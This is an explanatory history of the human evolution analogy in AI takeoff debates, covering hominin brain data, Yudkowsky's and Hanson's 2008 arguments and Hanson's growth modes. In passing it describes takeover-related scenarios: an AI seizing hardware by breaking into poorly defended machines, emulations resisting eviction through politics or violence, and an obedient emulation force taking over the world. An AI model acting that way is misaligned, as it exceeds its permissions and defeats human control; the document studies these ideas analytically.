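# How the human evolution analogy was used and revised in AI takeoff debates, 2008–2026

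## The human–chimpanzee gap and the question of AI takeoff

The human evolution analogy is an argument about artificial intelligence that uses the origin of humans as a precedent. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor from about six million years ago, and their brains have the same main parts in much the same arrangement. Yet only humans build cities, reactors and spacecraft. Some people infer that a modest change in the design of a mind can have enormous effects, and that AI may therefore go quickly from unimpressive to overwhelming. Others accept the biological facts but don't think they support this conclusion about AI.

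The analogy became a regular part of AI debates in 2008, when Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, argued about it at length on their blogs. Carl Shulman, who researches AI's long-term risks, also contributed. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote the best-known reply in 2018 and debated Yudkowsky in 2021. The 2021 dialogues also included Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, and Ajeya Cotra, who had forecast the arrival of powerful AI partly from the amount of computing that brains and evolution perform.

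### Six million years in figures

*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) used nearly gapless genomes to date the split between the human and chimpanzee lines to 5.5–6.3 million years ago. The oldest fossil that palaeontologists have assigned to the human line, *Sahelanthropus* from Chad, is about 7 million years old, so either the genetic estimate is slightly too recent or the fossil is not on the human line. Members of the human line after the split are called hominins. Writers in the AI debate often call them "hominids", which was once the usual term, but zoologists now use that word for the whole great ape family, including chimpanzees.

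Brains rarely fossilize, so researchers measure the space inside the skull. The averages below come from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023).

| Species | Period | Mean volume | Skulls | Multiple of chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | living | 405 ml | – | 1.0 |
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | about 7 million years ago | 360–370 ml | 1 | 0.9 |
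| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million years ago | 446 ml | 4 | 1.1 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | about 1.3–0.1 million years ago | 959 ml | 15 | 2.4 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Ice Age | tens of thousands of years ago | 1,499 ml | 29 | 3.7 |
| *Homo sapiens* | living | 1,330 ml | over 500 | 3.3 |

For the first few million years, hominin brains stayed about the size of an ape's. Most of the growth came later, in the genus *Homo*. Human brains have since shrunk by about 11 per cent from their size in the late Ice Age.

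Participants in the debate tend to use a rounder and larger number. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gave humans "around four times the brain volume of chimpanzees", and a footnote used the same factor for the step from *Australopithecus*. The measured ratios are 3.3 and 3.0 respectively. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, also describes a tripling over four million years. A ratio of four requires comparing the earliest hominins, at about 350 ml, with the large-brained humans of the late Ice Age. The informal argument still holds with the smaller figure, but any calculation of how much ability each extra unit of brain added should start from that figure.

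Specialists disagree about how smoothly hominin brains grew. Tattersall and colleagues see long periods of stasis, with most increases coming when new species appeared. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, separated changes within species from those between species across the hominin fossil record. They found that brains grew mainly within species, and faster in the more recent lineages. Part of the disagreement is about where one species ends and the next begins, which can seldom be determined from fossils. Anyone who cites human evolution as a clear case of either sudden or smooth growth is therefore taking a side in this dispute.

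Hominins began making stone tools when their brains were barely larger than a chimpanzee's, and their methods then changed slowly. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) dates the oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi 3 in Kenya, to about 3.3 million years ago. Key also estimates, from the spacing of the known sites, that hominins may have begun to flake stone as early as 3.9 million years ago. The Oldowan, a tradition of striking sharp flakes from stone cores, appears from about 2.9 million years ago, and hand-axes from about 1.75 million. *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin* (Braun, Palcu Rolier and colleagues, 2025) reports that toolmakers at Namorotukunan, another Kenyan site, made tools in much the same way across three layers that span 300,000 years.

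The later dates are close together. Longman and Shaw's *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* (2025) puts the earliest evidence of *Homo sapiens* at about 300,000 years ago, the domestication of plants and animals at 12,000 to 10,000 years ago, and the start of the Industrial Revolution in Britain in the late 1700s. Farming has therefore existed for about 0.2 per cent of the time since the split from chimpanzees, and industry for about 0.004 per cent.

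### How fast, how continuous, how localized

Takeoff is the period when AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People debating takeoff often mix up how long that period lasts, whether AI far beyond human level comes after AI that is nearly as powerful, and whether one project gets far ahead of all the others.

In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, an AI begins a chain of self-improvements that does not level off, and it might take years, months, days or seconds to become superintelligent. Retellings of the debate usually present Hanson as the one who expected a slow takeoff. Scott Alexander's 2022 blog history of the dispute, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, says he expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, spread over decades or centuries. Hanson's own numbers do not fit that description well, and on calendar speed alone the two men were closer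 than their reputations suggest. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson expected the next great economic transition to take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to month. It currently doubles every fifteen to twenty-five years, depending on the estimate.

Continuity is a separate matter. In a continuous takeoff, slightly weaker AI already has very large, though slightly smaller, effects before the most powerful systems arrive. Christiano put this in a form that economists could in principle test. He predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with less than 3 per cent for doubling in twenty-five. So even this forecast, which sounds cautious, includes unprecedented economic upheaval. In a hard takeoff,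 or "foom", the world goes from fairly ordinary conditions to superintelligence without a long stage of this kind, leaving little time to react.

Christiano's path became known as "slow takeoff", a name that has caused a good deal of confusion. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* points out that a smooth takeoff may well be quicker in calendar time, because AI starts to speed up AI research earlier. Alexander (2023), in *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep. The forecast he was reviewing, by the researcher Tom Davidson, had AI going from being able to do a fifth of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becoming clearly superhuman within another year.

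A takeoff is localized if one project or system outgrows the rest of the world instead of growing with it. In Yudkowsky and Hanson's collected debate, Hanson proposed Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, as someone who might have pulled ahead of the world by building tools that helped him build better tools. Yudkowsky replied that if a group makes only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, a 50 per cent improvement in its own methods increases its total progress by only half a per cent. The rest of its progress comes from outsiders, who have it too. A project can pull ahead only if it can do for itself most of the work it would otherwise get from other people, and Yudkowsky thought that a self-improving AI might manage this where Engelbart could not.

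Any combination of answers is possible in principle. A single firm could pull ahead of its rivals through smooth progress, and a sudden discovery could spread to everyone within weeks. However, people tend to combine the answers when they explain why takeoff matters. In Alexander's version, a slow takeoff leaves time to test weaker systems and bring in governments, though no single actor is in charge. A fast takeoff requires alignment theory to be ready beforehand and gives control to whoever builds the first such AI. The time to prepare depends on speed and continuity, but who ends up in control depends mostly on localization, so that question needs its own evidence.

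### The argument and its weak points

Without its illustrations, the analogy looks like this:

1. Natural selection, a search process without foresight, made a small change to the design of an ape's brain.
2. The effects of that change in the world were vast.
3. AI development is also a search through possible designs for minds.
4. So a small change to the design of an AI may have vast effects too, and may have them suddenly.

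The human–chimpanzee gap is hard to dismiss as evidence that a hard takeoff is possible, since something similar has happened once. People disagree about whether it is also a reason to think a hard takeoff is likely.

The hominin record supports localization most directly, since one lineage gained the ability to reshape the planet and its nearest living relatives got no share of the benefit. The fossil evidence on continuity is open to dispute, as the disagreement over brain growth shows. The fossils can't be used to estimate takeoff speed without a way to convert evolutionary time into engineering time. Alexander tries matching the 500 million years since the Cambrian, when most major groups of animals appear in the fossil record, to the history of AI since 1955. On that scale, the seven million years he allows between chimpanzees and humans come to about one year. He calls the comparison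 forced, and it is, because a different starting point for either history would give a different answer and biology provides no basis for choosing one.

One objection to the analogy concerns the size of the change. A threefold difference in brain size is large for two related mammals, but AI developers routinely make bigger changes. OpenAI's GPT-3, an early language model, had about a hundred times as many adjustable parameters as its predecessor, GPT-2. Brain volume may also be the wrong measure, and people have proposed neuron counts or changes in wiring instead. Yudkowsky himself thought that most of the human advantage lay in better "cognitive algorithms", meaning the way the brain processes information. He reasoned that if scaling up *Australopithecus* had been enough, the evolutionary path to humans would have been much shorter. But brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so selection might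 have enlarged it slowly even if only size mattered. And if the algorithms did change, no one can tell from skulls whether the change was small.

A second objection is that the dates fit badly with attributing human achievements to the size of the brain. *Homo sapiens* had lived for nearly 300,000 years before anyone farmed, and its brain was, if anything, shrinking when the most spectacular achievements began. Something besides brain volume must explain the timing. Tattersall and colleagues suggest a switch to symbolic thought about 100,000 years ago, which they link to the invention of language. That would be a change in how minds work, but it would still have come some 90,000 years before farming. The main rival explanation is culture, the slow accumulation of knowledge that no individual could have worked out alone. Yudkowsky recognized the difficulty, and his outline of the 2013 report,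 posted as *New report*, includes the question of how much of the credit belongs to humans being individually smarter than chimpanzees and how much to a one-time gain by the species. An AI that learns from human writing starts with much of that accumulated knowledge, so a one-time gain of this sort need not happen again.

The analogy also depends on how alike the two searches are. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more surviving offspring, whereas AI companies look for systems that people will find useful. Christiano bases his reply to the analogy on this difference. A chimpanzee's success hardly depends on its ability to design technology, so evolution could leave easy improvements in that ability untouched for millions of years, while a company would pursue them at once. González-Forero's mathematical model suggests an even looser connection between brains and what selection favoured.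 In the model, hominin brains expand without any direct selection for brain size, because the genes that affect them also affect the ovarian follicles that mature late in development. This link appears only under certain conditions, including a challenging environment and something like cumulative culture. This is only one model, and the cause of the expansion remains uncertain. If it is right, selection was not directly favouring bigger brains, let alone engineering ability. Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson from this lack of direct selection. He argues that minds shaped by selection for chipping flint and outwitting rivals turned out to be general enough to build nuclear plants, without any selection for that ability.

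## Yudkowsky in 2008: one lineage pulled away, so one AI could

In blog posts from November and December 2008, Yudkowsky argued that at some point one AI would improve over weeks or hours, rather than years or decades, until it was far smarter than anything else around. Hanson put the chance of a single hand-programmed AI going suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 per cent, and guessed that Yudkowsky put it at more than 10 per cent. Yudkowsky's posts are in the e-book of their debate. Most of them mention human evolution, though he never based the forecast on it alone.

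### Brains as a new kind of search

Yudkowsky started from the idea of an optimization process, meaning anything that reliably hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. Almost no random arrangement of car parts will drive, but engineers can find one that does. Natural selection also finds rare arrangements of matter that survive and reproduce, though far more slowly. On this view, some of the great turning points in the history of life were changes in how the search itself works.

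*The First World Takeover* begins with the first molecule that copied itself. Before then, nothing in the universe built on earlier successes. A long-lived star, for example, did not make the next star last longer. Some of the molecule's copies had errors, and a few of those errors improved copying. The better copiers multiplied and produced errors of their own. Everything alive today descends from that molecule. It had no partners to trade improvements with, because nothing else around it was producing any. Hanson agreed with all the important parts of this history.

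Animal brains made little difference on this scale for hundreds of millions of years. What a cat learns is lost when it dies. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can work out how to build what the other builds. According to *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, a post from June 2008, humans were the first animals whose brains could both invent an enormous range of things and build on earlier inventions, through language and later writing. Natural selection takes millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

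### The Believer and the Skeptic

Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains*, posted on 23 November 2008, presents this last transition as a dialogue between two observers. They have watched the whole history of the universe but have never seen an intelligence, not even their own. Some apes with hand-axes have just begun to talk, and the observers disagree about what will happen next.

The Believer predicts that brains will design complex machines by building on one another's work. The Skeptic takes this to mean that brains might be 50 per cent faster than natural selection, in which case they would need another eight billion years to catch up. The Believer means closer to a thousand times faster, with whole machines designed in centuries. The Skeptic points out that animal brains have been around for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the kind. The Believer agrees, but replies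 that the first replicator had no precedent either.

The Skeptic is sure that better brains must bring diminishing returns. The Believer asks why, in that case, brains have kept getting larger, and the Skeptic attributes this to sexual selection. The Skeptic also makes a good practical objection, which is that cells build things with ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins, and brains have no equivalent. The Believer can only answer that brains will think of a way, which sounds to the Skeptic like magic fairy dust. When the Skeptic demands a mechanism, the Believer suggests abstraction. A brain can examine a few designs and learn something about others it has never tried, whereas natural selection has to test each one in the world.

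Much of the joke is that the Believer is too timid. The most daring prediction in the dialogue is that, a billion years later, brains might design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as ten years. Yudkowsky wanted readers to notice that the Skeptic is wrong despite sounding sensible throughout, and that the Believer is right but can't explain how any of it will happen.

The Skeptic then asks why only one species should take off. The Skeptic says that chimpanzees share 95 per cent of the hominin genome, and that most of the selection that produced hominin brains also shaped theirs. So if hominins turn out to be good at trading ideas, chimpanzees should be 95 per cent as good. Even if chimpanzees are worse at everything, the two species should still gain from trade, because each can specialize in what it is relatively best at. The Believer replies that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee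 will take more effort than the chimpanzee's help is worth.

The 95 per cent argument infers shared design work from shared genes, then similar ability from shared design work. The second inference works only if ability rises in proportion to design work. Suppose ability is f(x), where x is the fraction of the design work done so far. The Skeptic needs f(0.95) to equal 0.95 × f(1), but if f climbs steeply near the end, f(0.95) could be close to zero. Chimpanzees have no science at all, so proportionality is plainly wrong for the ability to build up ideas. This is the most secure result in the dialogue, but it doesn't show why proportionality fails. A sudden jump in individual intelligence would produce the observed gap, but so would a small difference that mattered only after many generations of accumulated knowledge.

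Asked why chimpanzees can't keep up, the Believer admits that it is a good question and offers five possible explanations:

1. Learning might earn compound interest while a brain matures, so that a slightly faster learner gets further ahead every year.
2. Slightly better machinery for abstraction might produce abstractions that let a mind move through possible solutions much faster.
3. A brain might become powerful enough to control itself, which would create a feedback loop.
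4. Thinking might have a built-in threshold, where a single missing gear makes the difference between walking and flying.
5. Hominins might have started down a steep slope of genetic changes, one after another, that chimpanzees had not yet started down.

The Believer adds that all five could be true and multiply one another's effects. Which of them is right matters a great deal for AI. If there is a threshold in the nature of thinking, programmers would presumably face it too. But a steep slope of genetic changes would depend on what helped certain African apes reproduce, and AI developers might not face the same slope because they start from somewhere else.

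Yudkowsky leaned towards the steep slope. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight . . .*, posted the next day, he guessed that modelling other individuals had improved hominins' models of themselves, which helped make language possible. He guessed that language then led to politics, which gave an advantage to those who could outwit others. He called the guess unoriginal, wasn't sure of the order of these steps, and noted that he had a sample size of one.

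In *Hard Takeoff* (2 December), Yudkowsky wrote only that the human–chimpanzee gap "lightly suggests" a threshold. In favour of one, he noted that the two brains have similar anatomy and that human artefacts suddenly improved some tens of thousands of years ago. But he also noted that a few million years is long enough for a good deal of complex adaptation. He ruled out a literal missing gear, since evolution can't build a machine around a part that isn't there yet. He also considered that humans might have become more curious and begun to use the brainpower they already had in new ways. In that case, AI would not show the same jump, but it would be more effective at early stages than the hominin record suggests. Christiano gave much more weight to a similar idea ten years later.

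### Three uses of the same example

Yudkowsky used the hominin case to make sudden change seem less absurd, to show that a close relative can miss out on the gains, and to suggest that returns to better brains were not falling.

The dialogue is most useful for persuading someone that an unprecedented upheaval is possible, but it doesn't help them estimate how likely one is. "Nothing like this has ever happened" was a bad argument before the first replicator and again before humans. But in almost any century of the past four billion years, an observer who predicted that no such upheaval was coming would have been right.

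Yudkowsky seems to have accepted this. When a reader asked under the post how it was not a surface analogy, the reply was that it was one, and that if it proved anything the debate would already be over. The e-book omits that exchange, so it can't be used to confirm who wrote the reply. But another commenter attributes the admission to "Eli", and a later comment, evidently by the post's author, similarly concedes that AIs are not like humans and says the main point of the analogy is to avoid "absurdity bias", the habit of dismissing whatever sounds ridiculous. He is just as modest in the posts he signed. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* describes its own argument as "mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions.

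The admission is a little awkward, because Yudkowsky used "surface" to criticize other people's analogies. In *Failure by Analogy* he mocked the idea that artificial neural networks must work because they look like brains, when they resemble biology about as closely as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. In the discussion of *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, Hanson complained that Yudkowsky kept dismissing his historical growth patterns as surface similarity. Yudkowsky offered a test in *The Weak Inside View*, where he said he became suspicious when someone extended a pattern past a change in its cause. Human engineers produce Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power, so there is no reason to expect the same pace once machines do the engineering. By this test the chimpanzee comparison is also a surface analogy, since natural selection made hominin brains and programmers make AI.

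Chimpanzees did not share in the gains made by the human lineage. Hanson objected that this comparison exaggerates how far a leader can get ahead, because useful genes can't cross between species, whereas people copy one another's innovations. Yudkowsky's main answer had little to do with chimpanzees. He argued in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* that AIs of different designs would struggle to exchange what they had learned. Two programs seeing an apple for the first time would each form their own concept of it, and each would store what it later learned about apples in a form the other couldn't readily use. Biological humans would find it even harder to share in the gains, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a living brain.

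In 2008 programmers mostly had to train their systems from scratch. They now routinely start from a model that someone else has trained, so the argument about rival AIs no longer holds up well. The argument about humans holds up better. It also matches the chimpanzee case more closely, because in both cases a slower kind of mind cannot use the improvements that a faster kind is making.

The claim about returns is the most ambitious of the three. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, posted on 1 December, Yudkowsky treated natural selection as a search that applies roughly constant effort, and asked whether its progress had slowed. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* had not taken ten times as long as the earlier step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Human brains were three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, not a hundred times, and building one did not seem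 to require a thousand times as many genes as building a chimpanzee's. He concluded that the search for better brains had not met diminishing returns up to at least the human level.

This depends on the effort having been constant, and he wasn't consistent about whether it was. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight . . .* denies that selection sped up during hominin evolution, but a week later *Recursive Self-Improvement* allows that selection on brain proteins may have accelerated over the last few million years. If it did, steady progress could hide falling returns, much as a mine can maintain its output by hiring more miners as the ore gets poorer. By the time Hanson objected that a fourfold difference in brain size was far from enough to rule out diminishing returns, Yudkowsky had already retreated to the weaker claim that selection on brain genes had been stronger in hominins, but nowhere near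 a thousand times stronger. That makes a very steep fall in returns unlikely, though a mild one is still quite possible.

His figures were also loose. *Hard Takeoff* states that hominin brains grew by a factor of five in about five million years, but measured skulls show a factor of four at most. He compared brain size, which is an input, with the impressiveness of human tools, an output that nobody had measured and that depends heavily on accumulated knowledge. He tried to strengthen the argument in 2013.

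### Adding self-improvement

Hominin evolution did not involve a mind that redesigns itself. Natural selection improved hominin brains, but those brains did not make natural selection work any better. Humans later invented writing and science with much the same brains as the first farmers. Yudkowsky called whatever does the designing a "protected" level, which very few changes had ever reached. His main example of such a change was sex, which altered how selection itself worked by mixing the genes of two parents. In *Life's Story Continues* he added that little of this kind happened between the first sexually reproducing animals and humans.

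An AI capable of AI research would have no such protected level. Suppose someone asks it, as an ordinary programming task, to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI uses the old algorithm for its own memory, it can install the new one in itself and start the next task with a better memory. The mathematician I. J. Good had already called the possible result an "intelligence explosion".

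Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with compound interest. If the owner of a bond spends the interest, the total received grows in a straight line, y = mt, where t is time and m is the payment per year. If the owner reinvests it, growth depends on the amount already there, so dy/dt = my, and y grows exponentially, as e^(mt). More generally, he replaced y = f(t) with dy/dt = f(y). He didn't think anyone could describe a real AI by solving such equations, but he concluded that a process that feeds on its own output will probably either fizzle out or explode.

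He gave examples of both. A program that makes other programs run 20 per cent faster could be run on itself. On a generous assumption, the faster version has time to find a few more improvements, which brings the gain to 24 per cent, then 24.8, but never past 25. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, could modify its own rules of thumb, including its rules for making rules, but it too stopped improving. The explosive example was the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started up in Chicago in 1942. Each fission caused 1.0006 more on average, and the reactor's neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994, the reaction would have died away.

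Yudkowsky thought that a gradual takeoff would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns, and he compared it to flying through a keyhole. But under his own equation, a wide range of laws leads to neither a stall nor an explosion. Suppose that progress without feedback was already slowing down, so that f(t) = √t. With feedback, dy/dt = √y, and y grows roughly as the square of time. This growth is faster and never stops, but the percentage growth rate falls steadily. The same is true for any power of y between 0 and 1.

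However, growth that follows a smooth curve can still finish very quickly. Yudkowsky noted that computer chips ran at two billion cycles a second, while neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second. An AI might also acquire five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, by renting it or by breaking into poorly defended machines. These points don't depend on hominin evolution, and they support a short takeoff more directly than the equations do.

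The hominin record matters to the self-improvement argument mainly as evidence about f. Yudkowsky reasoned that if blind selection could keep improving brains without slowing down, an intelligent designer should manage at least as well. He acknowledged that intelligent designers might make the easy improvements first and then slow down, even where blind search had sped up. But he thought this was a fairy tale people told to argue for a gentle takeoff, and he asked why the easy improvements should run out at the human level instead of far above it. That's a fair question, but we can't answer it from the hominin record, which stops at humans.

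### What follows without self-improvement

*Hard Takeoff* points out that human intelligence was a break with the past even though no hominin ever rewrote its own brain. Similarly, AI programmers could make every change themselves and still stumble on a modest one with enormous consequences, and people could then have little to offer the resulting system in trade. The hominin case supports both as real possibilities, and weakly supports the idea that the change would be a jump.

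The evolution analogy doesn't support a takeoff of weeks or hours. Hominins needed millions of years, and even after they had language, the Believer expects the matter to take another ten or twenty million to settle. To get the short timescale, Yudkowsky needs fast hardware, self-improvement or both. He also needs a reason to go from one species outgrowing another to one AI outgrowing all other AIs. Self-improvement could provide it, as he argued when he compared AI with Engelbart's team, but only if rivals can't copy the results.

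Yudkowsky declined to rely on the human–chimpanzee gap. He wrote in *Underconstrained Abstractions* that resting his whole argument on the threshold of human intelligence would have made a simpler story, but that more than one story fits the same history. He preferred to list separate reasons to expect a sudden rise, not all of which had to be true.

He also said what would count against his view. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, he considered an AI that can't really modify itself and that its programmers improve fairly smoothly up to average human ability. He thought this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree. His analysis ruled out the programmers then improving it just as smoothly past the level of a very smart human, to mildly superhuman ability, without an intelligence explosion.

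## Hanson: humans as one growth transition among several

Hanson agreed that the appearance of humans changed the course of history, but he grouped it with the farming and industrial revolutions because the world economy grew far faster after each of those. He therefore thought forecasters should ask what all these transitions had in common, instead of picking the one in which a single lineage took over.

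Hanson called this an outside view. People take an inside view of a project when they imagine in detail how it will go, and an outside view when they check how similar projects went. Hanson thought people were biased towards inside views, and that almost everyone who wrote about advanced AI was taking one. In his post *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), he tried to see how much he could conclude without one.

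### Four growth modes

Hanson calls a long period of steady exponential growth a growth mode. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he identified these modes by fitting curves to estimates of world output over two million years. For most of that time nobody recorded output, but population is a fair guide to it because nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. He used three exponential terms, for hunting, farming and industry, and listed the earlier growth of animal brains for comparison. The speed-ups in the last column follow from his doubling times.

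| Mode | What grew | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Doublings | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | largest brain | 550 million years ago | 34 million years | about 16 | – |
| Hunting | world output | 2 million years ago | 224,000 years | 8.9 | about 150 times |
| Farming | world output | 4856 BC | 909 years | 7.6 | about 250 times |
| Industry | world output | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | over 9.2 | about 140 times |

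The late date for industry comes from the way Hanson joined the modes. If x is the output from the old kind of growth and y the output from the new, he took the total to be (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). When a is large, the economy switches abruptly to the faster mode, and when a is close to zero, the change is very gradual. The best fit was 2.4 for farming, a sharp transition, and 0.094 for industry, a transition so gradual that the new kind of growth overtakes the old only in 2020. Hanson had no value of a for the origin of humans.

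Hanson assumed that the next speed-up would resemble one of the earlier ones. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, by each of the three speed-ups in the table gives a new doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. To estimate the date, he assumed that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. Industry had already lasted for more doublings than hunting or farming, which would make the next transition overdue. If industry lasts for as many doublings as brain growth did, the transition comes in 2072. In his illustration of a new mode, the economy grows by a larger factor in six years than it had in the previous two million.

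These numbers are less certain than they look. Hanson also tried a simple sum of four exponentials, which fitted almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent compared with 1.7 per cent for his preferred model. The simple sum splits industrialization into two smaller speed-ups, and extrapolating from it gives a doubling time of about three weeks to four years. When he fitted both models only to data up to 1900, the simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred model predicted 22-fold.

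In his later article for engineers, IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson also made an arithmetic error. He wrote that a speed-up of 60 to 250 times would shorten a fifteen-year doubling time to between a week and a month, but the correct range is three weeks to three months. His range is roughly right only if the starting point is the growth paper's 6.3 years. Any of these doubling times would still mean a far greater upheaval than the industrial revolution.

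Hanson thought machine intelligence was the most likely cause of the next growth transition. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a cheap substitute for human workers would affect almost everything, whereas even a miraculous improvement in manufacturing would affect only a small part of the economy. He expected the substitute to be emulations, which are software copies of individual human brains. Growth could take off even if emulations were no smarter than people, because factories could make new workers far faster than parents can raise them.

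The origin of humans is the transition that matters most here, but it is the weakest entry in Hanson's series. Its 150-fold speed-up compares the doubling time of the largest animal brain with that of the human population, which Hanson admitted aren't directly comparable. The hunting mode also depends on a handful of population estimates, and the genetic study behind the oldest one found only that exponential growth couldn't be rejected. Because the hunting mode begins some four million years after the split from chimpanzees, it isn't evidence of what the split itself changed. Hanson's claim that the transitions were of similar size is reasonable for farming and industry, but close to guesswork for humans.

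Human history may not have had separate growth modes. An essay from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy describes long-run growth as super-exponential, meaning that the economy doubled faster, on average, as it grew. If so, farming and industry could be parts of a single accelerating curve. Hanson had tried the simplest curve of this kind, which had an average error of 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004. More elaborate versions may do better, but the data support few firm conclusions. In the online discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one participant who had written a highly mathematical paper on the subject doubted that the mathematics gave more insight than informal argument, because the data were so bad.

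### Why early humans won so completely

A two-week doubling time would roughly fit Yudkowsky's scenario if a single project accounted for all the growth. But Hanson expected most of the world economy to speed up together, because the first mover's advantage seemed to have shrunk with each transition. Humans' nearest relatives shared none of the gains from the human transition, while the first farmers and industrialists gained a smaller lead over everyone else. Britain, which began the industrial revolution, gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe.

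Hanson offered three explanations in *Outside View of Singularity*. First, fewer generations now pass each time the economy doubles, so a lineage with an early lead has less time to multiply. Assuming 25-year generations, about 9,000 passed per doubling in the hunting era, 36 in the farming era, and fewer than one today. Second, people now share information better, so a new idea can spread without its owners replacing everyone else. Third, regions depend more on one another, which makes it harder for a small group to displace its neighbours. The first explanation is weak for AI, since software can be copied in minutes, and Hanson relied more on the other two.

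Hanson's answer about chimpanzees, in a comment under Yudkowsky's dialogue *Surprised by Brains*, also relied on information sharing. (The comment is unsigned in one online copy of the thread, but Hanson and Yudkowsky's e-book prints it under Hanson's name.) He argued that because useful genes rarely cross species boundaries, a key improvement to the early human brain could spread only as humans spread. Differences in language and culture also slow the spread of innovations among humans, but enough still spreads to limit what the first people with an innovation can gain from it.

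Hanson's point about how easily innovations spread is the best part of his case, and it doesn't depend on his growth figures. It explains why humans won completely and Britain did not. It also turns the chimpanzee comparison into a question about AI that people can investigate: what would stop one project's innovations from reaching the others?

Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was treating a better brain like a better tool. Living humans couldn't install better brains, he said, even if AIs traded them among themselves. He added that humans could now deliberately move genes into chimpanzees, but only after gaining a large technological lead. Hanson answered that Yudkowsky still hadn't argued the key point: why one AI's discoveries would not soon spread to other AIs, and why an unfriendly AI would use them for war instead of trade.

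The two men worried about different groups being left behind. Hanson argued that if improvements leak from one AI to another, no single AI is likely to outgrow the rest. But a population of AIs could still leave humans behind, as humans left chimpanzees behind.

Hanson expected that wages might eventually fall too low to live on, but that people who owned land or machine-making businesses would see their wealth grow about as fast as the economy. Shulman doubted they could keep it. In Hanson's scenario, most emulations earn barely enough to rent the hardware they run on, and the hardware's owners evict them when their skills go out of date. A million copies of the same programmer might all be evicted at once. Shulman argued that they would probably use politics or violence to survive. He added that if their owners could control them well enough to prevent this, someone could use an equally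 obedient force of emulations to take over the world.

Hanson replied that ordinary people in poor societies had accepted slavery, starvation and the killing of the elderly, mostly without totalitarian rule. He also suggested ways to prevent revolts, such as introducing new versions slowly so that the old ones would find it harder to coordinate. This is an odd reassurance, and it leaves human safety dependent on property rights that most of the population would have strong reasons to overturn.

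Leaks between AIs would also have to be very fast to stop one firm from pulling far ahead. In an economy that doubles every fifteen years, a firm three months ahead of its rivals is about 1 per cent ahead. If one firm found a way to double every two weeks and nobody else did, after three months it would be about ninety times as large as rivals that started at the same size. Rivals might copy the method within days if they had AIs to do the copying. But a reader of *Outside View of Singularity* objected that farming and industrial methods are hard to keep secret, whereas a company can keep an AI's code on its own server. Hanson's historical pattern doesn't show whether faster copying or greater secrecy would have the stronger effect.

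### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky also objected to the series itself. In the e-book, he accepted that outside views work well for problems with similar causes, such as estimating how long a routine project will take. But he thought a self-improving AI would be something new, and if he had to compare its scale with anything, he would choose the dawn of life. He complained that using one word for human brains, farming, industry and AI came very close to assuming Hanson's conclusion.

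Hanson replied that every comparison leaves things out, and that a good one keeps the features relevant to the question. He gave the example of a hammer, whose weight and volume matter to someone carrying it but whose colour and texture matter more to someone hanging it on a wall. For questions about growth, he preferred concepts that economists had tested for decades to those Yudkowsky had worked out himself. He did not treat the series of growth transitions as a law, and estimated a 25% to 50% chance that it would not continue.

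Hanson also tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against history. If the biggest speed-ups come from changes in how the search for new designs works, the arrival of human culture should have had a far greater effect than farming or industry. He saw no sign of this in the growth rates. Yudkowsky had also treated writing as a major advance in human thinking. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and Hanson thought farming was much more likely to have led to writing than the reverse.

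Yudkowsky answered that growth was the wrong thing to measure. If the supply of prey is fixed, a new kind of wolf that uses 10 per cent more energy and hunts 20 per cent better will replace the old kind. The total number of wolves will fall, even though evolution has produced a better hunter. He wanted to measure how quickly new designs appear, but had no way to do so. Hanson said that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his ideas to the historical record, he hoped there was other data to connect them to. That was a fair demand, but Hanson's own figure for the origin of humans was too weak to refute Yudkowsky.

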